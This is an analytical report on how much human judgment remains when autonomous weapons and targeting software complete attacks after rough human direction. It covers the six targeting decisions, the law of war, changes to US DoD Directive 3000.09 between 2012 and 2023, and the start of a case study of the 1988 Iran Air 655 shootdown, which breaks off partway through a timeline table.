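# How much human judgment remains when AI completes targeting after rough human direction

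## What people and machines decide in an attack

According to Ukrainian officials and experts cited in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators sent a Russian drone towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone reportedly picked its own target in the last stretch of its flight and exploded nearby, killing three people. This division of decisions between people and machines is older than artificial intelligence. A naval contact mine explodes against whatever ship touches it, and states first agreed limits on such mines in 1907. In both cases a person gives rough direction, meaning an instruction that fixes some features of an attack, such as the area or the category of target, and leaves the particular object to a machine. Newer software can recognise far more kinds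 of object than a mine's fuse can, and armed forces also use it much earlier in the process, to find and rank possible targets.

United States policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it gives no number or test for "appropriate". Whether the phrase allows or forbids anything depends on what decisions an attack involves, and these include more than the final decision to fire.

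### From intelligence to impact

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American targeting manual, divides targeting into six phases. A commander sets objectives and limits. Staff study the enemy's systems, such as its fuel supply or air defences, and propose targets within them. Specialists then work out which weapons would have the desired effect and how much damage each would do nearby. The commander approves, changes or rejects the resulting list, and units receive their orders. The units plan and carry out the attack, and analysts then assess the damage.

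That process is for attacks planned days or weeks ahead. For targets that turn up during the fighting, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) gives a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors detect something (find). Operators establish what and where it is (fix) and keep it under observation (track). Somebody decides to attack it and chooses the means (target), the attack takes place (engage), and somebody checks the result (assess). Operators have to identify the target twice. At the fix step they make a "positive identification" from the object's observed characteristics, and just before the attack they need a "combat identification", a picture accurate enough to support the decision to attack.

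The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out every step of the sequence after a much shortened approval. Commanders gave rough direction to people long before they gave it to software. A pilot on armed reconnaissance, for example, is given an area, a period and some types of target, and decides the rest. According to the Marine Corps manual, guidance for such attacks should go beyond a ranked list of target types, and may also cover timing, restrictions on munitions, who may authorise an attack and how much risk is acceptable. A pilot can interpret a brief instruction by considering what the commander evidently wanted, while software has only the instruction and its programming.

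### The six targeting decisions

These phases describe how staffs organise their work, which differs between armies. To help compare cases from several wars, the checklist below lists what people or machines had to decide before the weapon struck. It was created for this report and does not come from any treaty or manual.

Take an invented case. An enemy brigade is advancing on a river and draws its diesel from a civilian fuel depot at the edge of a town. The depot has four storage tanks in a row. Houses stand along the northern fence, and the town's clinic runs its generator on the same fuel. If people make every decision, they settle:

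1. **The kind of target.** The commander decides to go after the brigade's fuel.
2. **The place and time.** It will be this depot, on Tuesday at ten in the morning, when most of the neighbours are at work or at school.
3. **The particular object.** A planner picks the southernmost tank, the one farthest from the houses.
4. **Its identity.** An analyst checks that this tank really holds the brigade's diesel.
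5. **The expected harm to others.** Another analyst estimates who would die or lose their home, and what the clinic would do without fuel.
6. **Whether to go ahead or call off.** A pilot watches the depot by video until the last moment and can turn away.

An army can hand these decisions to a machine one at a time, starting with the choice of the particular object. Suppose it sends a drone whose software recognises storage tanks. The software compares the camera's image with a stored description, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls a target profile in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and steers the drone at whatever matches. On Tuesday the northern tank, beside the houses, happens to match best, so the drone dives at it. A person still estimated the harm, but for the southern tank, so the estimate does not apply to this attack.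 Because the software chooses the tank, the analyst could have approved the attack properly only by estimating the harm from hitting each of the four tanks and accepting the worst result.

The next decision is what the object is. The profile describes a white cylinder of a certain size, which could also be a water tank for the town's fire engines. Even if the tank holds fuel, the camera image doesn't show who uses it.

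Software could also estimate the harm. It might combine the blast radius with a table of residents and return a figure of two, even though the table dates from before the war and three displaced families have since moved into the houses. That figure may still be better than a tired analyst's guess, but someone who sees only the figure cannot tell whether it is.

Once the drone loses its radio link, a human can no longer call off the attack. If a school bus then stops at the fence at two minutes to ten, the drone will fly on unless its programmers planned for buses. The pilot with the video feed would have turned away.

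If the instruction covers the whole district instead of the depot, and any time before dark instead of ten o'clock, the commander no longer chooses the specific place and time either. The drone could then strike a heating oil tank on a farm or the propane at a petrol station. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons policy, is based on the distinction between weapons that apply force to a "what" and those for which a commander has stipulated "where and when". The drone confined to the depot falls somewhere between the two, while the one allowed to search the district has a "what" but only a very broad "where and when".

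Software can also make the last remaining choice, the kind of target. The commander then specifies only a military result, such as keeping a brigade from reaching the river by Thursday, and the software decides whether to hit fuel, bridges or lorries.

Machines may do some of these jobs better than people. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States argued that "smart" weapons have increased states' control over force, because sensors and computers let personnel choose when, where and how to use it. The argument has some merit. A camera over the depot at 9.59 picks up things that an officer who approved a list on Monday could not have known, and a guided weapon is less likely than an unguided shell to hit the houses. The checklist therefore records who or what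 settled each matter, without assuming that the human choice was better.

### Information, time and the power to refuse

Listing a person as the decision-maker shows little about how much judgment they used. Three further tests, also devised for this comparison, apply to each decision a person made: whether they had the information, the time and the practical power to refuse.

Suppose an officer has to accept or reject the estimate of harm at the depot. How much judgment she can exercise depends on her information, her time and her power to refuse. She may have this morning's pictures and know the age of the population table, or she may have only the figure two. She may have an hour, or twenty seconds with thirty other targets waiting. Her power to refuse depends partly on whether the drone stays on its launcher if she says no, and partly on rank and habit. If her superiors expect her to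 approve everything and she would have to justify each refusal in writing, she has less of that power than she appears to have in the diagram of the system.

The tests set no threshold for how much human judgment is enough. An officer can have plenty of time but nothing to look at, or excellent images but only four seconds to study them. If a machine made the decision, the tests apply to the person who let it, and cover what that person knew about how the software would behave in that place and whether they could have held it back.

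### Loops, aids and guidance

Much of the debate uses cruder terms, which describe where a person stands in relation to a "loop". With a person in the loop, nothing fires until someone authorises it. With a person on the loop, also called supervisory control, the machine acts unless someone stops it. The American Patriot air-defence system offers both, as the Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it will not fire without an operator's authorisation, and in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator halts it. If the operator is confused or looking elsewhere, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode.

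Hawley reserves "in the loop" for systems in which people make all or most of the decisions. Common usage is looser and can mislead, because it depends only on who makes the sixth decision, whether to authorise the strike. Someone who authorises the strike on the depot is "in the loop" in this sense even if software chose the tank, identified it and estimated the harm.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets for people to approve. Because these systems do not fire weapons themselves, the ICRC leaves them out of its analysis of autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. But when the person approving a target has no other information, a decision-support system may in effect determine which object is attacked, what it is identified as and how much harm is expected.

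Terminal guidance is the steering of a weapon through the last part of its flight, by a pilot or by onboard software. Meduza noted in *NYT* (2026), its account of the Zaporizhzhia strike, that until recently Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision at scale only for terminal guidance, with the drone locking on to a target that an operator had chosen. Software that holds a drone on the southern tank after a pilot has marked it makes none of the six decisions, while software that looks for a tank makes at least one. The two drones could carry the same camera and computer, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to tell from wreckage or video which decisions the software made.

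Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on a machine's output, and it can let errors through even with a human in the loop. It takes two forms. A person may miss what the machine misses, as when the software leaves the clinic off the map and the analyst never looks for one. Or a person may follow the machine when it is wrong, as when the analyst approves the water tank as diesel although the photograph shows fire hoses coiled beside it.

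### Judgment and control

Human judgment and human control are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An artillery commander may spend a morning weighing whether to shell a depot, but has no control over the shell once the gun fires. An operator whose button press is required for every launch has control, but may exercise little judgment, if any. The United States gave much the same example in its 2018 paper, describing an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes. It also argued that automating routine tasks can improve an operator's judgment by leaving more time to understand the situation.

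This is why American officials prefer the word "judgment" and resist "control". Most other governments that have taken a position do not share that preference. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that at United Nations talks in March 2026, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

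The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. The American objection is strongest against control in the sense of operating the weapon by hand, which few people who ask for human control mean. The ICRC, in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, asks for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between what the user intends and what the weapon ends up doing in a specific attack. An artillery commander who knows the target and the shell could meet that standard, but the commander who sent a drone to look for tanks until dark probably could not.

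Apart from terminology, the United States and the ICRC disagree about how long a human judgment remains valid, though both accept that it becomes outdated. US policy can count even a strike on an authorised target as "unintended" if the facts have changed since the authorisation, for instance because of a cease-fire. To address this, it requires weapons to be designed to finish within the time the commander intended, or else stop or request further input. The ICRC also wants limits on area and duration, as well as a person who can watch the weapon and switch it off.

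### What the law of war asks people to judge

Three duties in the law of war (also called international humanitarian law) apply to the six decisions. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it, but accepted in its 2018 paper that commanders must make the legal judgments that distinction and proportionality require, whatever weapon they use.

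Distinction means that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship qualifies by its nature, but the depot qualifies only by its use, because the brigade fills up there. If the brigade switches to another supplier on Monday night, the depot may be a civilian object on Tuesday morning, even though it looks the same. If there is doubt about an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, the protocol requires attackers to presume that it is civilian.

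Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The harm includes foreseeable indirect effects, such as the clinic losing its generator. The rule gives no formula for weighing harm to neighbours against the military value of destroying the diesel. In American doctrine, the collateral damage estimate informs the commander's judgment of proportionality, but someone still has to make that judgment.

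The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. In the ICRC's view, choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. For example, the rules may require an attacker to use a piloted drone if it could turn away from a school bus and the autonomous weapon could not.

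The protocol addresses some of these obligations to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and both the ICRC and the United States hold that people, not machines, are responsible for meeting them. They differ on how far in advance a person may do so. The ICRC treats the attack as starting when someone activates the weapon, so that person must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time during the period, would meet these obligations. The United States replies that the machine need not make legal assessments itself, and that an autonomous weapon confined to an area that is a military objective resembles artillery fired at that area. If the whole depot counts as a military objective, that analogy would cover a drone allowed to pick any of the four tanks, so long as the commander has weighed the danger to the houses from striking each one.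 It would not cover a drone searching the district. The ICRC wants a new treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, which would rule out both drones.

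## How the Pentagon came to require "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American position in this dispute comes from an internal Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it on 21 November 2012, and the department reissued it with changes in January 2023. It binds only the department. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in a review of the new version that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones.

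### Drafting the 2012 directive

Paul Scharre, then a policy official at the Pentagon, led the working group that drafted the directive. According to the paper the United States submitted to the UN talks in 2018, the group considered how the department had used autonomy in weapons, what lessons it had drawn and what uses might come next. Past uses included the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with an automatic mode for shooting down missiles close to a ship, which the Navy had relied on since 1980, and Patriot batteries, which had shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The 2018 paper argues that operator error often causes such accidents and that better training and closer adherence to procedures could prevent them. That lesson probably explains why so much of the directive deals with testing, training and the design of displays.

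The drafters defined an autonomous weapon system by two functions, selecting targets and engaging them. According to the legal scholar Saxon (2016) in *A human touch*, they chose these functions to focus on the point where a weapon becomes lethal and where human judgment and the law of armed conflict apply. Under this definition, software that only flies an aircraft to its destination does not make the aircraft an autonomous weapon.

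The policy's central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", applies to how weapons are designed. A weapon meets it if people are able to exercise that judgment when they use it, whether or not they do so in a given attack. A separate clause requires whoever authorises, directs or operates the weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

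The wording was permissive from the start. In 2018 the United States said it reflected a "deliberate decision to permit" weapons whose programming makes targeting "decisions". In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), Scharre explained that the directive sets out a process for reviewing weapons but does not state the department's overall policy on autonomy and human control.

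Early readers interpreted the directive very differently. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) found that it had a basic requirement for a human to be "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force. Yet Duck of Minerva's *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012) had already pointed out that the directive's definitions include weapons that no human supervises. The second reading was better, because the drafters defined an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human intervention after activation, and they provided a procedure for approving such weapons.

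### Why the directive has no "loop"

Horowitz (2025), a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, states in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive intentionally does not require a human in the loop. One of his reasons is that the phrase suggests continuous supervision, which many existing weapons do not allow. Nobody approves every move of an ordinary radar-guided missile after launch, for example. His other reason is that people use the phrase to mean different things. A general who approves a mission is in a loop of some kind, even if no one can recall the missile that a pilot fires on that mission.

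The Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, illustrates the same problem with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, but on the loop if it is only managing speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases.

Horowitz speaks with most authority about the 2023 revision. The evidence for what the drafters intended in 2012 is less direct. It consists mainly of the wording itself and Scharre's remark seven years later that the wording had not settled the matter. Still, the drafters defined and allowed for weapons that act without further human input, so they can hardly have meant to require a human in the loop for every shot.

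Senior officers nevertheless kept citing such a requirement. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, told reporters that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls him "simply wrong". Horowitz reports that many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive prohibited autonomous weapons altogether, and he complains that such myths have slowed their development. If he is right, the department held back more because people misread the directive than because of what it actually said.

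Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision to start or end their use. So the government has been willing to use the phrase as a rule.

### Why "judgment" and not "control"

In 2018 the United States gave other reasons for resisting a standard of human control, besides the difference between thoughtful approval and reflexive button-pressing. It argued that the means of controlling a weapon vary so much between systems that lessons from one may not apply to another, and that any detailed standard might soon be obsolete. It also argued that treaties on the law of war aim to protect civilians and have never tried to increase control for its own sake, so control is useful only so far as it serves that aim. As an example, it described an Air Force system that takes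 over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and then hands it back. The pilot loses control for a few seconds, but the system does what any pilot would want by preventing a crash.

Horowitz adds that "meaningful human control" would require more supervision than many precision-guided weapons receive, let alone unguided ones. This is a fair objection to any definition that requires a person to be able to intervene until impact, and several of the proposed definitions that DiNapoli compares require some ability to intervene. But he also criticizes his own government for often treating control as manual control. He would call control meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" what a system does, and careful testing before deployment can help make that possible. By that definition, he argues, the United States already applies a standard of meaningful human control without admitting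 it.

Human Rights Watch prefers the word "control" to "judgment" because control covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. In 2023 the Pentagon deleted several uses of "control", including a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that the deletions were "for technical accuracy" and that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment.

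The department still uses the word "control" to define semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous, and so avoids the special review for autonomous weapons, only if "operator control is retained over the decision to select" targets. The 2012 version used "human control" in the same place. The department therefore relies on control for the most important distinction in its own policy, even though it objects to control as an international standard.

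### What changed in 2023

Department rules require a review of each directive within ten years, so a new version was due. Horowitz also cites advances in AI, widespread misunderstanding of the old text, and the war in Ukraine, where jamming had shown the weakness of drones that depend on a radio link. An official quoted in a Department of Defense news report called the new version "a clarification, not a major change". That description is accurate for the central sentence but less accurate for some later clauses in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

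| Clause | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Central sentence | Weapons "shall be designed" to allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Weapons "will be designed" to allow them |
| Operator | "Human operator", with "operator" defined as a person | "Operator", still defined as a person |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
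| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group; a type or class of target is not enough |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No equivalent clause |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those that defend crewed bases, or crewed platforms from on board | Also networked weapons placed elsewhere, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles |
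| Waiver of senior review | Three officials may request it, but legal review remains | Any one of four officials may request it; no exception for legal review |

Some of these changes are less alarming than they look. Dropping the word "human" before "operator" has no effect, since an operator is a person in both versions. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023) told readers not to worry about "bots controlling bots". The official who briefed Human Rights Watch said the change from "shall" to "will" followed the department's style guide.

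The limit on area is a real addition. In Scharre's reading, the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the limits depend on what the commander and operator intend, so the area need not be small. If the commander wants a drone to search a whole district until dark, a drone that stays in the district and stops at dark complies.

Human Rights Watch also objected to a new definition of "unintended engagement", the kind of failure the directive is meant to minimise. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, while the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears the new wording would exclude a strike that hits its target but also wrecks civilian infrastructure. The fear seems overstated, because both definitions also include "unacceptable levels of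 collateral damage".

The directive exempts some systems entirely, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions and mines, so its standard of appropriate human judgment does not apply to a naval contact mine. Other weapons must follow the directive's general rules on design, testing and training but are exempt from the senior review. These are semi-autonomous weapons, some supervised defensive weapons, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

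The 2023 revision widened the exemption for defensive weapons. As Scharre explains, the old version required people to be at the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now a supervised weapon can defend a base from somewhere else on the network. It can also defend an uncrewed ship or vehicle, where the new text does not repeat the condition that the attack be urgent or overwhelming. In both versions, exempt weapons may select only objects as targets. An autonomous weapon that selects people needs senior approval, but the directive does not forbid it, which is one of Human Rights Watch's main complaints.

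The 2023 text omits a 2012 clause on lost communications that matters for drones under jamming, and neither Horowitz nor Scharre discusses the omission. The clause required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not start choosing its own targets if the link failed. A drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails still needs senior review, because it has an autonomous mode. But designers of semi-autonomous drones, which are exempt from that review, are no longer explicitly told to make sure that jamming cannot turn them into autonomous ones. They have only the general duties to minimise failures and to have the weapon stop or ask for input if it cannot keep within the commander's intentions.

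### When has an operator selected a target?

Most weapons with some autonomy do not go through senior review because the department classes them as semi-autonomous. Such a weapon, once activated, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under this definition, software may still find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target. Of the six targeting decisions, the operator has to keep the choice of the particular object or group. There is no minimum for how long the operator considers that choice, or for what they know about the target apart from the software's suggestion.

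The 2023 change to the definition of "target selection" makes the boundary a little harder to draw because it replaced "determination" with "identification". A "determination" that a target is to be engaged is plainly a decision to attack, but an "identification" of a target for engagement could also describe recognition software putting a box around a tank. The better reading is that a person must make the decision and not merely receive the identification, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires operator control over "the decision to select".

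Another clause covers homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch. They fly to an area, switch on a sensor called a seeker, and home in on what it finds. The "acquisition basket" is the space in which the seeker can pick up a target. Such a munition still counts as semi-autonomous if its users rely on procedures to "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are those the operator selected. Hitting the selected target depends on good aim, good timing and knowledge of what else is nearby, because the munition itself may be unable to tell that target from another.

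A hypothetical example shows how broadly this can apply. An operator sees four enemy missile boats on the open sea and selects them as a group. That is a proper selection, since the 2023 text gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group. She launches a missile that will search wherever the boats could have gone. The boats can travel 30 nautical miles an hour, and the area has on average one other vessel per 100 square nautical miles.

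| Time from last sighting to seeker switching on | Farthest the boats can have gone | Area to search | Other vessels in it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2 nautical miles | 13 square nautical miles | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 10 nautical miles | 314 square nautical miles | 3 |
| 2 hours | 60 nautical miles | 11,310 square nautical miles | 113 |

The area grows with the square of the delay. After four minutes there is usually nothing else to hit, so the operator's choice determines everything except which of the four boats the missile strikes. After two hours her choice determines very little by itself, because the missile has to distinguish the four boats from more than a hundred other vessels. If its seeker can recognise these particular boats, she has still selected them. If it recognises only their model, she has chosen only a type of target and a stretch of sea, and the missile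 may strike any boat of that model there, including a neutral navy's boat that she has never seen.

The 2023 definition would exclude an openly worded order to hit any boat of that model, because a type of target is not a specific group. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the new text, since it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is. The 2012 version left "specific target groups" undefined, so someone could have argued that all the boats of one model in a given sea were a group. The clause on homing munitions is still loose, because it sets no minimum probability and no maximum delay or area. A crew that launched after two hours could have "maximized" the probability by following the best procedures available, even if it was still poor. There is also no upper limit on the size of a group. A "particular formation of enemy tanks" might have four tanks or a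 hundred, spread over a valley with farms in between.

Saxon had argued in 2016 that the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons was disappearing. His example was a new American anti-ship missile that could fly hundreds of miles and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight, though the United States classed it as semi-autonomous. The later definition of a target group addresses part of this criticism. If the missile's crew chooses a particular ship and the missile can find that ship, a person has made the selection, however long the flight. Saxon's criticism still holds where the missile has only a description of its target and other ships match it.

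The same test complicates a claim the United States made at the UN talks in 2018. The US cited an anti-radar missile and an artillery shell that sense "categories of targets" and guide themselves to them, and denied that this delegated any decision to a machine. Under the 2023 definitions, choosing a category of target is not enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous. Such a shell is semi-autonomous when its crew fires it at a particular tank formation, but it would be an autonomous weapon if they fired it into a valley where tanks might turn up.

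### Software that proposes targets

The directive covers decision-support systems only if they form part of a weapon system. The 2023 version excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which the 2012 version did not explicitly do. DiNapoli illustrates this with three American technologies from a 2020 Army exercise. TITAN, a ground station, gathers and combines data from many sensors. Prometheus recognises threats in those data and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches the targets to weapons. Michael Meier, a senior Army adviser on the law of war, concluded that none of the three is a weapon system and that the directive therefore does not govern them.

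If an artillery crew then fires ordinary shells at the coordinates, the directive does not apply, even though software found the target, identified it and recommended the weapon. The software is not a weapon, and the shells are unguided. The directive might apply if the department treated the whole chain as a single weapon system, a term the directive leaves to the department's general dictionary. But on Meier's reading, an attack in which a person only approves the machine's proposal can avoid the standard entirely, while a drone that chooses which tank to attack has to meet it.

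In 2020 the department adopted ethical principles for AI, under which its personnel must "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using the technology. These principles apply even to AI that is not part of a weapon, so DiNapoli slightly overstates the case in writing that the department's target-nomination software has no "public-facing governance" unless it is embedded in a weapon. But the principles do not require the senior review that the directive does, and they define "appropriate" no better. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, which introduces an interview with Horowitz, the real risks come less from killer drones than from generals who trust their dashboards too much. If that is right, the directive covers the smaller part of the problem.

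### Is the phrase empty?

Human Rights Watch criticizes both versions of the directive for not making clear what "appropriate levels of human judgment" are or who decides. The phrase is empty unless it would forbid some attack that the law of war and the testing rules allow.

Horowitz gives the fullest account of what it requires, which is an informed human decision before the use of force, so that someone is accountable. He applies this to several weapons:

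- With the Phalanx, a commander authorises the ship's defence and an operator switches the gun to automatic.
- A future air-to-air missile might look for its own target after launch, with no way to call it back. Here a commander has authorised force and an operator has fired the missile.
- A future uncrewed aircraft might hunt enemy bombers on its own during a mission. In this harder case, the judgment Horowitz describes is that of the commander who authorised the mission.
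- An autonomous tank would probably need much more oversight and a narrower mission, because a battlefield on land is so cluttered.

In the missile and aircraft examples, people decide on the kind of target, the broad place and time, and whether to launch. The machine selects the object to strike and determines whether it is what it seems to be. Horowitz counts this as appropriate human judgment, so his reading of the phrase allows attacks in which people give only rough direction. It would still forbid a weapon that activated itself, or one that a commander sent out with no idea what it would do, though hardly any armed force would want to use a weapon in either way. How much information a decision requires to be "informed" remains open.

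The phrase has some content, but very little. Human Rights Watch is right that the directive does not specify a level of human judgment, but only partly right that nobody has the job of deciding what is appropriate. For weapons that go to senior review, three named officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment. The directive names no one to make that assessment for a semi-autonomous weapon, or for a particular attack with a weapon already approved.

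### Is it a standard like reasonable care?

Vague terms can still work as law, and the law of war already uses some, such as the duty to take all "feasible" precautions. Opinio Juris's *DOD Directive on "Autonomy in Weapons Systems"* (2012) welcomed the directive's use of a general standard flexible enough for all military systems. The United States took the same view in 2018, saying that what is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, circumstances and even functions of a single weapon. DiNapoli compares his preferred standard, meaningful human control, to the "reasonable person" in accident law, and the comparison might seem to suit "appropriate" judgment equally well.

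The comparison fails because reasonable care got its meaning from lawsuits by injured people and the published court decisions that followed. A driver can find out that courts have held people liable for speeding in fog. Victims of a strike cannot sue under an internal Pentagon directive, and the department does not publish a series of decisions on what level of judgment was too low. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked again in 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. In January 2026, Deveraux (2026) was still urging the department, in a monograph from the US Army War College Press, to define appropriate human judgment.

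The requirement also has no equivalent of the law's "reasonable person" standard, and it leaves open what the judgment should be appropriate to. The 2018 paper suggests an answer by treating the central aim as ensuring that weapons do what commanders and operators intend. Engineers can test for that, but a weapon can perfectly carry out an ill-considered order, and the officer who gave it may have had poor information and no time to think.

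Saxon predicts that the standard will eventually become "ineffective and irrelevant" as autonomous technology gets faster and the military advantages of speed become harder to resist. One reply is that the standard can adapt, because people can exercise their judgment before launch, when they have more time, as they do in all of Horowitz's examples. This reply preserves the standard but confirms much of Saxon's worry. In 2018 the United States expected that, as autonomous functions improve, there would be more situations in which they are "more appropriate than manual control". If the appropriate level of human involvement falls whenever machines become faster or better, armed forces will never breach the standard by going too fast. For a gun that shoots down missiles, a lower level may well save lives, including those of civilians, but the word "appropriate" does not limit the argument to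 such cases.

### Does its meaning lie in testing, training and review?

Another reading, which the text supports well, is that the phrase is a general name for the procedures that come with it. In 2023 the Department of Defense told the heads of the armed services to design weapons that allow appropriate levels of human judgment, and said this "will include developing and implementing" doctrine, training, testing and safeguards. The 2012 version listed similar tasks but did not introduce them this way. In another paper for the UN talks, the United States (2019) called internal procedures for testing and review "essential" to carrying out the law of war. Scharre's description of the directive as a process also supports this reading.

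Read this way, the standard rules out a good deal. The department may not field a drone whose software has not undergone realistic testing, or one whose display trained operators cannot readily understand. An approved autonomous weapon needs new approval if engineers change it to seek substantially different targets or work in substantially different surroundings. Commanders must use weapons in keeping with their testing and approval, so they cannot send a drone approved for attacking ships on the open sea to look for lorries in a town. Before development begins, reviewers must check that the weapon's design and planned use take account of risks to people and things that are not targets. Scharre welcomed this requirement as an important addition.

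To reassure weapons developers, Horowitz calls the review a simple checklist that any weapon should be able to satisfy. This description also indicates how little the directive adds to the rules for other weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The waiver clause no longer excludes legal review from what can be waived, although a separate passage still requires the services to carry one out.

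The reviewers' checklist includes whether the weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgment, and it lists testing, safety and legal review separately. If the phrase meant only those procedures, the separate item would be unnecessary. The reviewers must therefore be looking for something else too, but the department has not published what it is.

Of the three readings, this one still gives the phrase the most definite content, but that content mostly concerns the weapon and the training of its users. It helps only a little with the three tests of a person's judgment in an attack: information, time to decide, and the power to refuse. The directive requires that operators get clear feedback about the state of the system, but it does not specify what they should know about the target. It sets no minimum time for a decision. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on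 and off, but the directive does not require that anyone be able to stop an autonomous weapon after launch.

The drone sent to the fuel depot could meet all these requirements. Engineers could have shown that it recognises storage tanks reliably, its operator could have completed the course, and three senior officials could have approved it for use against fuel depots. The commander could still launch it without considering the houses beside the northern tank. The directive requires the commander to use "appropriate care" and comply with the law of war when launching it, and the commander would have that legal duty even without the directive.

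## Iran Air Flight 655: people misread a target that the computer had right

People can make all six targeting decisions themselves and still strike the wrong target. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays, had correctly recorded the airliner's climb and transponder code from take-off until the missiles struck.

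Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the military investigation. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of two senior officers, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The three men had the same evidence but disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered.

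### Seven minutes

American warships were in the Gulf to escort tankers during the war between Iran and Iraq. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked one of the warships, USS Stark, in May 1987, and commanders had since received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. When the Airbus took off, Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats, which had fired at its helicopter.

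The times below are Iranian local time, and the distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance and altitude recorded by Aegis | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor looks at the airline timetable |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
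| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports a possible F-14; one of the ship's two main guns jams |
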